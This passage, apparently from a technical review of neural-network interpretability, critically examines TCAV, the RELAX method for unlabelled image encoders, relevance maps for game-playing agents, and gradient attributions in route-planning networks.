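The sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations $h$ move in the concept's direction. The gradient depends on every later layer, so moving in the same direction can raise one class's score and lower another's. In the toy network, suppose the concept's direction in the first hidden layer is $v = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The gradients of the original output at that layer are 4, −14 and 2, so the sensitivity is −5.2. For the output equal to three times the third unit of the next layer, the gradients are −3, 12 and 27, so the sensitivity is 4.8.

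The published score, TCAV, is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. A direction that passes this test may still not represent the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties.

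### The caption experiment

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of captions replaced by random words. To estimate how much each network relied on the picture, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

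They call this standard approximate. Accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but the network may still use a caption when there is one, since the two can be redundant. The check also covers only a few networks and classes.

They then asked 50 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to interpret saliency maps of the networks trained with fully reliable and fully random captions. Each person saw maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People correctly identified the more important of the two in 52% of cases, against 50% by chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

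This result concerns what people understand from pixel maps, not whether the maps are faithful. A faithful map might mislead viewers if thin, sharp letters stand out more than a large, faintly marked cab. Participants also did not see TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would understand those better.

In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign typical of moderate disease had a relatively high TCAV score for mild disease. This is consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate, but Kim and colleagues did not alter the concept to test whether it caused those errors.

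### Encoders without labelled outputs

Many image encoders produce a long vector whose individual numbers have no names. A gradient needs a single number to start from, so a map of the whole vector requires some way of combining its dimensions. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapted the plain gradient by averaging it over the $D$ dimensions of the vector $h$:

$$S = \frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{\partial h_d}{\partial x}$$

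This average is the gradient map of a linear head that gives every dimension the same weight. Since no one trained that head, the map describes an arbitrary use of the representation. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If a pixel's derivatives are 3 for one dimension and −3 for another, its average score is 0, although changing the pixel would change the vector. Flipping the sign of the second dimension in every image's vector would raise the score to 3 without changing the similarities between images.

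RELAX, the method that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose, avoids gradients. It hides random parts of the image 3,000 times and measures the cosine similarity $s$ between the original vector $h$ and the vector $\bar h$ of the masked image. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 where the mask leaves a pixel visible and 0 where it hides it, with values in between at blurred edges, the pixel's score is the average

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\big]$$

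RELAX gives a pixel a high score if the masked image's vector stays similar to the unmasked image's vector when that pixel is visible. A gradient could not replace the masks, because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 for the unmasked image, so its gradient there is zero. The KL divergence caused the same problem in attribution patching. RELAX reduces the change to one number, so it cannot show which dimensions changed, and cosine similarity ignores the vector's length.

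The experiments used three versions of a ResNet50 encoder, one trained with labels and two without. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the highest point of the RELAX map fell on an object in 68% to 73% of cases, compared with 60% to 67% for the averaged gradient. Any labelled object counted as a hit, so a map could score well by finding objects in general.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also report better faithfulness for RELAX, but they measured it with AlexNet, a separate classifier. The result is only indirect evidence that the highlighted pixels matter to the encoder, since it shows that they matter to AlexNet. In a small preference study, 13 people chose among maps for ten images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or a version of it that hides uncertain regions, which is evidence of plausibility. Some findings rest on visual inspection alone, such as the observation that one encoder made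 little use of a second bird in the background of a photograph.

### Agents that play games

In systems that act, researchers can check a map against behaviour. Beylier and colleagues studied programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. They first score the units of the last hidden layer by their relevance to the program's output and keep those that account for 90% of it. They then trace each unit back to the screen and add up the relevance within each object, such as the ball or the paddle. For one screen, the score of object $o$ is

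$$h(o) = \sum_k R_k\sum_{p\in o}R^{(k)}_p$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of hidden unit $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit. The first factor depends on the head, and the second depends only on the earlier layers.

In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in programs trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in programs trained with A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN programs failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO programs played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display affected none of them.

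In each of 100 trials on a two-ball version of Pong, a trained program could reach only one ball. The programs mostly went for the ball with more relevance, even when the balls swapped colours. In one version, the second ball brought no reward, but it still received some relevance and the programs sometimes went for it. The main patterns in both games also appeared with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the image.

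These tests are stronger than inspecting heat maps, which left most interpretability claims in this field unverified. They support the totals for whole objects but provide little evidence about individual pixels or hidden units. A third case study has less support. The maps indicated that simulated arms that had to press buttons relied more on joint position than on sight, and Beylier and colleagues suspected overfitting. When the buttons moved during training, relevance on the buttons rose significantly. This measures a change in the maps, and only a test that blocked one of the senses would show how much the arm depended on it. Gradient scores matched patching results in one robot-control model but not in another, which is a reason for caution.

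### Equally faithful maps that highlight different inputs

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, examined networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on six versions of the planner. Altering the data of the customer with the highest gradient score changed the next choice in 46% to 52% of steps. Averaged over the six versions, the three methods were within two percentage points of one another.

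The methods nevertheless differed in which kind of information they marked as important. In the versions with a standard attention encoder, the gradient put about 60% of its scores on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave more weight to delivery times. DeepLIFT put the largest share on the planner's running state, such as the remaining capacity. Afifi concludes that equally faithful maps can lead to different explanations.

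This can happen because the test ranks customers by the sum of their feature scores, then alters whole customers. Two methods can pick the same customer, one because of its order size and the other because of its delivery time, and get identical results. The test therefore shows that the methods are about equally good at finding influential customers, but not which is right about the constraints. Altering only the delivery times, or only the order sizes, would help settle that.

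Retraining gave the opposite pattern. Planners trained from different random starts agreed on the top-scoring customer only about half the time, but agreed on the dominant kind of constraint in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the version. This agreement does not show that the dominant constraint is correct, because a method with a systematic bias would also give consistent answers.

Afifi also repeated the alteration test on planners with random weights. With the attention encoder, the choice changed in 47% of steps for trained planners and 27% for random ones. With the two graph encoders, which have the structure of the route network built in, the choice changed in 47% to 49% of steps for trained planners and 12% to 14% for random ones. Afifi infers that part of the attention encoder's map comes from its architecture. But the comparison measures how easily each planner's choice changes,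 and a planner with random weights may switch easily because its options have nearly equal scores. Comparing the maps before and after randomisation would test the inference more directly.
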